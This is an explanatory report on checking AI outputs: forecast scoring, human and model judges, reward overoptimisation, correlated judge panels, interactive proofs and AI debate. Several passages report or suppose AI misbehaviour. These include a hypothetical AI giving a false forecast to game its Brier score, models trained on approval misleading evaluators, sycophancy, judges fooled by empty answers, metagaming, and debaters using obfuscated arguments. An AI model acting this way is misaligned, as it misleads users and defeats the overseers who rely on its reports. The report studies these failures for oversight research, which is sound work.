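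Agreement between forecasts is also less informative when they share errors. If individual forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts is off by about 1 point. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7 points, and adding more models barely improves it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) observes that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and paid little attention to how correlated models' errors are. Until users know how correlated the errors are, ten models agreeing on 2050 should reassure them little more than one model does.

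### When the outcome is disputed

People may disagree about what happened even after the event. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings. When Paleka and others had an AI search tool resolve questions, it got between 1% and 5% of them wrong.

Mistakes in resolution also change which forecasts score best. If an event has a 99% chance and the resolver reverses the answer 3% of the time, the question will resolve as yes about 96% of the time, and an AI trained on such scores will learn to forecast 96%. That does little harm to a user planning a picnic, but it's serious for rare disasters. With the same error rate, an AI would learn to forecast about 3% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

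Long-range questions are harder to word because their writers can't foresee every borderline case. India, for example, tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998. Tetlock's group recalculated the scores with India counted as a declared power from 1988, and the results hardly changed. Recoding one disputed border between China and India mattered more, raising the 25-year Brier score from 0.15 to 0.17. Other forecasts can't be scored because the information has disappeared. The funder Open Philanthropy points out in an essay that an agency may stop measuring a variable reliably before the forecast comes due.

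Forecasters sometimes avoid arguments about definitions by naming a person to judge the outcome. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question will be easy to resolve, but strictly speaking these are forecasts of what Bostrom will say.

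### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose an AI gives a dam an 80% chance of failing this winter, so engineers reinforce it and it holds. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64, which is very poor, although the warning may have saved a town. A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. If an AI gives a bank a 90% chance of collapse and frightened customers withdraw their money, the bank's collapse will make the forecast look excellent.

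The remedy is to make the forecast conditional, such as an 80% chance of failure if nobody reinforces the dam and a 2% chance if somebody does. The engineers need both numbers, but they can take only one course of action, so the other forecast will never resolve. If they reinforce the dam, observing it can't show whether the 80% was right.

An AI that is trying to get a good score can exploit this. Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects the AI rates as more likely to succeed. The AI estimates that project A has a 60% chance and project B has 5%. If it reports these estimates, the manager picks A and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it claims that A has a 3% chance, the manager picks B, whose near-certain failure is easy to predict, and the AI's expected score improves to 0.0475. The false forecast about A is never scored because nobody tries A. The Brier score rewards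 honesty when the forecast doesn't affect what gets scored, but here the forecasts determine which project is tried and scored.

Randomising some decisions restores the incentive to forecast honestly. The manager could follow the forecasts 90% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, which gives the project with the worse forecast a 5% chance of going ahead. If that project goes ahead, the manager multiplies the AI's penalty by 20 to offset the low chance of this happening. If the other project does, the manager multiplies the penalty by 1/0.95. The AI's expected penalty is then the sum of its expected Brier scores on both projects. The lie about A now adds 0.56 to that sum, while the truth would add 0.24.

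This works for the same reason a clinical trial does, because chance, not opinion, decides who gets the treatment. It also has the same drawback, since the manager must sometimes carry out the project that looks worse. A company that makes thousands of small decisions, such as which customers to send a discount, can accept that. A government deciding whether to go to war can't choose at random, and it decides only once, so an AI's forecast for the option it rejects can never be scored.

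## How far can human or AI judges be relied on?

When no proof checker, experiment or later event will settle whether an AI's output is good, a person or another AI model has to read it and judge. A user who accepts the verdict relies on the judge instead of the AI that did the work. This helps only if that AI can't easily fool the judge.

Breast screening raises three questions that judges can answer with very different authority. The first is whether a particular mammogram shows a tumour. This is a hidden fact, because the answer exists but a radiologist has to work it out from an unclear picture. The second is whether screening with AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. This also has an answer, but informed experts can disagree about it because the evidence is thin; the Swedish trial didn't count deaths. The third is how many women a screening programme may treat unnecessarily for each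 life it saves. This is a question of values, and people who accept the same numbers can still disagree about it.

### What agreement among judges shows

When judges often agree, even about hidden facts, it may be because they are accurate or because they share blind spots, and the rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which. For example, if two radiologists each read 90% of images correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of the images and be right about 98.8% of those. If they trained together and always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every image but still be right about only 90%.

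When there is little evidence, agreement among judges mostly shows what their profession currently believes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated AI's progress. The two groups had much the same evidence, so asking both added little to asking one.

On questions of values, agreement among a panel's members shows what they prefer. Ten doctors may agree on one limit for unnecessary treatment and ten patients on another, without either panel being mistaken. The panel therefore needs to represent the people who will live with the decision, and a panel of AI models may not. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change.

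### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The correctness of a proof can't be observed directly, but mathematicians have long experience of judging it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful attempt to apply that experience to AI. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve them and produced 39 submissions. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, refereed the submissions, which were labelled with random animal names so that only the editors knew which system had written each one. Every submission received at least two reports.

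The referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it. The first two grades counted as passes. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referees would trust a competent specialist to repair the gap without anyone checking the repair.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 failed outright.

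Some of the errors show why the referees had to be specialists. One submission, on an equation for a randomly disturbed quantity, cited a theorem as if it held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which hid the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. Another submission deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but a reader without access to the paper could not have known.

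The AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A referee who checks a few steps at random may therefore miss errors, because most of the steps will be fine.

The referees didn't always agree. On one submission about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a claim that was probably true but wasn't in the literature, and they spent a long time looking for a way to prove it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which builds a test for model judges from the referees' reports, gives a rough idea of how common disagreement was. It drops one error-prone system and keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. The three systems with the best results had 13 failed submissions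 and 16 passes between them. If those are the systems the paper kept, the referees probably agreed about nearly all the failures and differed mostly over whether a passing proof needed small corrections.

Nobody knows how many wrong proofs the referees accepted. The contributors' own solutions show whether a statement is true, which was enough to catch supposed proofs of false statements. But those solutions can't confirm that a new proof of a true statement is correct, and several of the accepted proofs used a different approach from the human one.

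Verdicts also depend on the grading standard, so two referees could agree on all the mathematics in a proof and still reach opposite verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, leaving out the proof of a difficult lemma is a substantial error even if the overall strategy is clear. Under the policy for expert-level proofs, the same omission is minor if the solution states the lemma and gives a sensible route to proving it, and no one has found a reason why the route fails.

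### When the experts are wrong

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews the papers. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). In 2021 two committees reviewed 882 papers and disagreed on 23%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the reviewers did considerably better than chance. But in both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

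Review committees could disagree often without making any factual errors, so these figures aren't error rates. A reviewer who recommends a paper judges whether its results are correct, but also guesses how important they will turn out to be and takes a view on what the field should reward. Cortes and Lawrence later found no correlation between reviewers' scores for the accepted papers and how often other researchers cited them, which suggests that the guesses about importance were especially weak.

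Journal referees have more time, but they miss things too. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) compares a list of errors in a preprint with the 36-page version that *Communications in Mathematical Physics* published in October 2025. The published version corrects none of the errors, which include a reversed inequality and a sum that leaves out a nonzero term. This shows that publication doesn't guarantee that anyone checked each line. It doesn't show that the theorem is false, since a specialist could repair many of the errors.

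Experts can also be wrong when they write the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by the contributors. Most of the problems would take a world expert about a day or less. The team at first marked several correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When the contributors rechecked their solutions, they found and corrected subtle errors, and in each case the corrected answer matched Astra's. Astra's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

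A few errors in the answer key can make a strong model look much worse than it is. If four of the 50 answers had been wrong, a model that made only one mistake could have been marked as making five. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in leading physics benchmarks, where experts who regraded the answers found broken evaluations.

Chandra's team noticed these errors because the AI's answers differed from the experts'. If an AI and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have looked again. The team made this less likely by asking for numerical answers. Physicists usually give an answer as a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so checking it might have required a model judge. One problem, about hypothetical particles called axions turning into light, originally required a formula and now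 requires the rate at two specified masses. Two people who make different mistakes will almost never arrive at the same long number, so a match is strong evidence that the answer is right, unless both relied on the same faulty formula.

### Model judges on mathematical proofs

Human referees can't keep up with what AI systems produce. The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, invited the public to prove ten formulas involving constants such as π. It received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proof and more than a million lines of code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could help.

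Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, graded 137 written proofs and 120 sets of code as correct, partial or seriously flawed, once alone and once with a review pipeline. The pipeline runs the code, has an AI summarise the proof and the code separately, has an AI compare the two summaries, and gives all of this to the judge. The table compares the models' verdicts with those of human experts.

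| | Written proofs, no pipeline | Written proofs, pipeline | Code, no pipeline | Code, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Agreement from always giving the commonest grade | 39.4% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Incorrect or incomplete work graded correct | 12% | 8% | 30% | 15% |

On code, the judges without the pipeline did no better than answering "partial" every time. The pipeline raised their agreement by nine points and halved their false acceptance rate. On written proofs, the judges alone did much better than giving the same answer every time, and the pipeline slightly lowered their agreement.

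Even so, a pass on a written proof became a little more informative with the pipeline. The judges accepted 72% of the correct proofs without it and 64% with it, but a correct proof went from being about six times as likely to pass as a flawed one to about eight times as likely. For a user who first thinks a proof is equally likely to be correct or flawed, a pass raises the probability that it is correct to 86% without the pipeline and 89% with it. This improvement rests on only about nine fewer false acceptances among 411 verdicts. With or without the pipeline, the check is far closer to the weak check with a 20% false acceptance rate than to a kernel.

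The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Only one person graded each part of a submission, and Sorani and colleagues say the graders consulted AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex when grading. The summaries came from larger models in the same Claude and GPT families as the judges. If a summary, a judge and the expert all missed the same gap, this would count as agreement between the judge and the expert.

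### Choosing between research proposals

Judging which of two research ideas is better before anyone has tried them is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

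When a researcher chose a favourite from two proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, did so an estimated 77% of the time, based on 85 pairs.

Fable 5's score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. If all 19 models that Baig's team tested had been guessing independently, there would have been more than a one in three chance that at least one did about as well as Fable 5. Fable 5's score did rise with more reasoning, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of skill. But the other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing.

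The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because it covers only clear cases. In the first round of scoring, before any selection, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of 370 comparisons. Discussion alone didn't help, and afterwards they agreed on 49% of 353. Agreement reached 68% only among the 65 comparisons where the researcher was strongly confident after discussion, and it rose again when Baig and colleagues required a large gap between the scores.

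Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers have no insight. Suppose each of them picks the better of two proposals with probability q, independently of the others. Two of them will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two judges each choose correctly between two options with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 53% when q is about 62%, and 77% when q is about 87%. Two judges can therefore be right noticeably more often than not, yet agree barely more often than two coin flips would. But agreement alone doesn't show that judges are accurate. Researchers who all like the same fashionable methods could also agree 77% of the time, even if those methods produce nothing useful.

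When a model and human experts disagree about which research proposals will work, the only way to find out which is right is to carry out the research. The model may sometimes be right.

A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the published schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The commenter also pointed out that the models had no web search and did little reasoning. Both the researchers and the models might have done better with more time.

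Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

Model judges also tend to be too lenient. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed 1,099 machine learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the original reviewers' soundness scores. Current models showed a persistent bias towards optimism when judging these proposals. This bias is a serious problem when the proposals are AI-written, because those often look better than they are. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blinded experts rated AI proposals closest to real papers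 on presentation and furthest behind them on likelihood of success.

### What happens when an AI optimises for approval

So far, the judges have mostly assessed work that was not tailored to them. Once an AI has been trained on their verdicts, they can accept faulty work much more often, for the same reason that code written to pass a test suite can pass it without working.

Suppose a judge usually rates answers sensibly, but one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give it full marks regardless of the rest. If an AI submits a single answer, this hardly matters. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest, the quality will usually improve, and there is only a 1% chance that the answer was chosen because of the phrase. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The same judge therefore becomes less reliable as the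 developer chooses from more answers.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect judge. They used a large reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, as a stand-in for what people want. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

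For the method of keeping the best of n answers, they found that the true gain roughly followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. The gain is largest when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is twice that. If the gain peaks at 100 answers, for example, it returns to zero at about five million. Selection therefore moves the answers fairly slowly, while reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Larger reward models with more training data held up better, but the gain peaked with all of them.

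People can be fooled in the same way. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the training rewarded answers that looked right, and making a wrong answer convincing was easier than correcting it.

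In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings measure whether users liked an answer, but they are weak evidence of whether it was good for them.

Model judges can fail in cruder ways. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues report that several model judges often marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The judges had a reference answer to compare it with, which should have made the task easy. The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed because the model being trained had learned to write only openings like these. Training judges on examples of such empty answers largely fixed this weakness.

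More capable models may be able to exploit a judge's weaknesses without first finding them by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses what the company calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that does this can tailor its output to what the grader will see. Developers can catch this reasoning only when the model writes it down, and OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

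### Judges that make the same mistakes

When one judge is unreliable, using several helps less if they make the same mistakes, as model judges often do.

One source of shared error is that models favour their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. Using questions with known answers, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But they also found that models tend to stick with their own answers when they are wrong, which makes them less reliable for catching their own mistakes.

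An AI judge can share the errors of the model it checks, even when a different company built it. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

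A short calculation shows what this costs. Suppose n judges each score an output, and every score has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, if the judges aren't biased). If any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

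m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones.

| Judges on the panel | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.6 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A panel of judges with a correlation of ρ between them is never worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, however large it is. Two judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.6. A user who can pay for 20 runs of one model would therefore often do better to spend the money on a second judge that works differently, such as a specialist or a program that tests the claim.

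The formula is exact only for average scores from equally accurate judges, and using it requires an estimate of ρ. Kim's 60% can't be that estimate because it measures matching wrong answers, not correlation. The formula also doesn't account for deliberate attacks, such as an AI finding one argument that fools all 20 judges.

Outsiders may struggle to tell how independent a panel is. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that a reviewer who had no part in a project may still have used AI systems to check it. It also notes that the reference site MathWorld has added OpenAI's results to 11 entries, and warns against treating this as peer review. Readers who find a theorem in the original paper, an outside assessment and an encyclopedia might think three parties had checked the proof, when possibly only one had read it closely.

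### What makes judges more reliable

None of this means that judges are useless. Researchers have found several ways to improve them, some of which are cheap.

Hiding the author's identity keeps reviewers from being swayed by who wrote the work. At the WSDM conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin gave each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies. Hiding that an AI wrote something prevents both prejudice against it and undeserved respect for it, though reviewers can sometimes guess from the style.

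A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, 262 doctors helped write specific criteria for answers to health questions, such as whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care. When judging whether answers met these criteria, a model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. This works because each criterion is close to a factual question that is easy to check. The doctors have already settled the harder question of which criteria matter, and a rubric that omits something important will mislead every judge who uses it. On TASTE, giving models the researchers' rubric also helped most of them, but none came near the human figure.

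Combining judges from different model families reduces shared error, though the correlations above limit the benefit. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues found that a panel of three smaller models from different companies matched human judgments better than GPT-4 alone, at about a seventh of the cost.

Access to a trusted answer or the original sources can help much more. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make 20 comparisons of answers to mathematical questions, and it got 14 wrong. It got only three wrong when it first worked out its own solution and used that as a reference. The First Proof referees caught the invented theorem because they knew or could look up the paper it supposedly came from. Debate between AIs is meant to provide similar help by having an opponent point out the flaw.

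Sources are less useful when they don't contain the answer. *rTaste* (2026) describes research agents that read a recent paper, proposed five small follow-up experiments and predicted the results. Nobody had done these experiments yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate, but the agents' own reading and searching didn't measurably improve the forecasts. There is also no evidence that the experiment an agent picked as its best was better than the one it had written first.

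Almost all of these improvements were measured on work that no AI had optimised against the improved judge. Once developers train an AI on a rubric that catches careless answers, the AI can learn to include the phrases that the rubric rewards. A panel of judges can be overoptimised just as a single reward model can. Developers can watch for this by keeping some judges out of training and comparing their scores with those of the training judges. If the training judges' scores keep rising while the others' fall, the AI is learning to score well with those judges without doing better work.

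Organisers can also penalise bluffing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes First Proof's third round, in October 2026, in which 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately so that good writing couldn't make up for bad mathematics. A wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an admitted partial result received zero. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one gains, an AI trying to maximise its score should submit a proof only when it estimates that the referees are more likely than not to accept it. This discourages hopeful guesses and saves the referees' time, but it doesn't discourage an AI from submitting a wrong proof that it predicts they will accept.

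## Can an output be made easier to check?

How hard an output is to check depends partly on what the user asks for. If an AI gives only the largest number that divides both 8051 and 8633, the user has to trust the answer or redo the work. Asking for a certificate as well lets the user confirm the answer in a minute. When no certificate is available, the user may still be able to ask the AI randomly chosen questions, have a second AI challenge its answer, or demand a proof that a machine can check.

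### Checking a matrix product with coin flips

Much of scientific computing consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, or a trillion when n is 10,000. Suppose an AI returns a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that avoids repeating the work:

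1. Flip a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the lists from steps 2 and 3 differ.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI's answer, C, has 51 as the last entry. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the user rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the user misses the mistake. This happens for two of the four possible lists.

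Any wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, at least one entry is off by some amount d. With every other coin flip fixed, changing the flip for that entry's column from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that entry's row by d. The difference can therefore be zero, as passing requires, for at most one of the two settings. A wrong product passes twenty rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. When n is 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, less than a hundredth of the original trillion.

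Recomputing a few random entries would be a much weaker test than Freivalds' check. If only one of the 100 million entries is wrong, a random entry has a one in 100 million chance of being the wrong one, whereas Freivalds' check detects the error half the time.

The one-in-a-million bound applies to every wrong product, including one from an AI that is trying to deceive, but only if the AI hands over C before anyone chooses r. An AI that knew r would be (1, 1) could raise 43 to 44 and lower 50 to 49, and the total would still be 93. If the matrix has more than twenty columns, an AI that knew all twenty lists in advance could pass every check with a wrong product, because some error always cancels out in all of them.

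### Questioning a more powerful prover

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed a general theory of such checks, which they called interactive proofs. A verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that may have far more computing power and may lie. In a good protocol, an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but even a dishonest prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

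In a protocol called sumcheck, a verifier can catch a false claim by asking the prover questions. Suppose a verifier needs the sum of g(x, y) = x + 2xy over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, but the prover claims 5.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. The prover gives 3x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 5.
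2. The verifier picks x = 10 at random. The prover's formula gives 31 where the true one gives 40, so the prover now has to defend a second false total.
3. The verifier asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 10 + 20y, but the prover needs values that add up to 31 and gives 10 + 11y.
4. The verifier picks y = 7 at random. The prover's formula gives 87, but the verifier can work out for itself that g(10, 7) is 150.

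The prover gets away with a lie in a given round only if the false formula and the true one agree at the random number. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so with a billion billion numbers to choose from, this almost never happens. (If the prover had known that x would be 1, where both formulas give 4, its lie would have gone undetected.) This example adds only four numbers, but with 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds, provided that g is a short formula of this simple kind.

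In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Computer scientists believe that many of these problems have no short certificates.

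The theorem is limited for AI because the question has to be an exact computation and the honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computing time. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot lacks the theorem's protection, because a false answer doesn't force the chatbot to make further claims that the user can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares such a conversation to consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. In earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

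In 2024 Noga Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed training AI models to give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verifier. They demonstrated these self-proving models with a small language model that computes greatest common divisors and supplies the same kind of equation that certified 97 as the answer for 8051 and 8633. How often the model proves its answers depends on its training, but the protection against wrong answers holds for every input and every model. A developer can therefore safely reward a model for passing, because almost no wrong answers pass the verifier. Training against an ordinary test suite may find wrong outputs that pass.

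### Two AIs and a judge

Most questions that people ask AI aren't exact computations, so at some point a person has to judge the answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving that person a second AI to expose the first one's mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. The second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

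Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate of this kind can also settle any problem in PSPACE. They assumed that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge always decides the last narrow point correctly.

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. For example, it might claim that a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. If the number is 8051, the opponent can point to the range that contains the factor 83. But if the number has 600 digits and is the product of two huge primes, both AIs can quickly determine that it isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. The opponent then knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this an obfuscated argument and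 notes that a dishonest debater can use one to force a draw. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that people came up with such arguments in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the opponent into an estimator, which only has to give a probability for each claim instead of finding the flaw. For the 600-digit number, it can assign each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover must then pick a range and label the estimate too high or too low. Since the prover can't locate the factor either, it will usually pick a range without one. The estimate there is off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover earns a small reward, proportional to that error.

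Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can limit the prover's average gain, even when the argument is obfuscated. But for an honest prover to win, it must also know the right answer to every claim it makes along the way, and its argument must be stable. In a stable argument, if each claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4. An argument in ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% chances of error can add up to 10%.

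Stability matters because the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument can be broken down further. When d is 5, this is 1/4,096 for a ρ of 4 and 1/1,000,000 for a ρ of 10. In practice, training noise could easily hide differences that small. The protocol also rejects true answers that have no stable argument. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

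### What happens in actual debates

Debate can make training against a weak judge safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the judge also saw a critique from a model rewarded for winning against the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

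The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a limit on length, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming a judge who decides the final point correctly.

Judges also have to check the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The critic helped in three pairs, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critique. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference,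 so a user could get nearly all the benefit from a single critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people who weren't experts in the topics debated. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies. Participants chose between the statements before and after the debate.

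| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, after hearing a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group of people, with a weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The figures in the first row are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. They started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Debate clearly helped them, but 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than tossing a coin. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

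Having the two AIs cooperate may work better than debate for some judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had them work through their differences step by step. With one pair of models, this did 6.3% better than debate when the judge was weakest, but about 3% worse with two stronger judges.

### Code that comes with a proof

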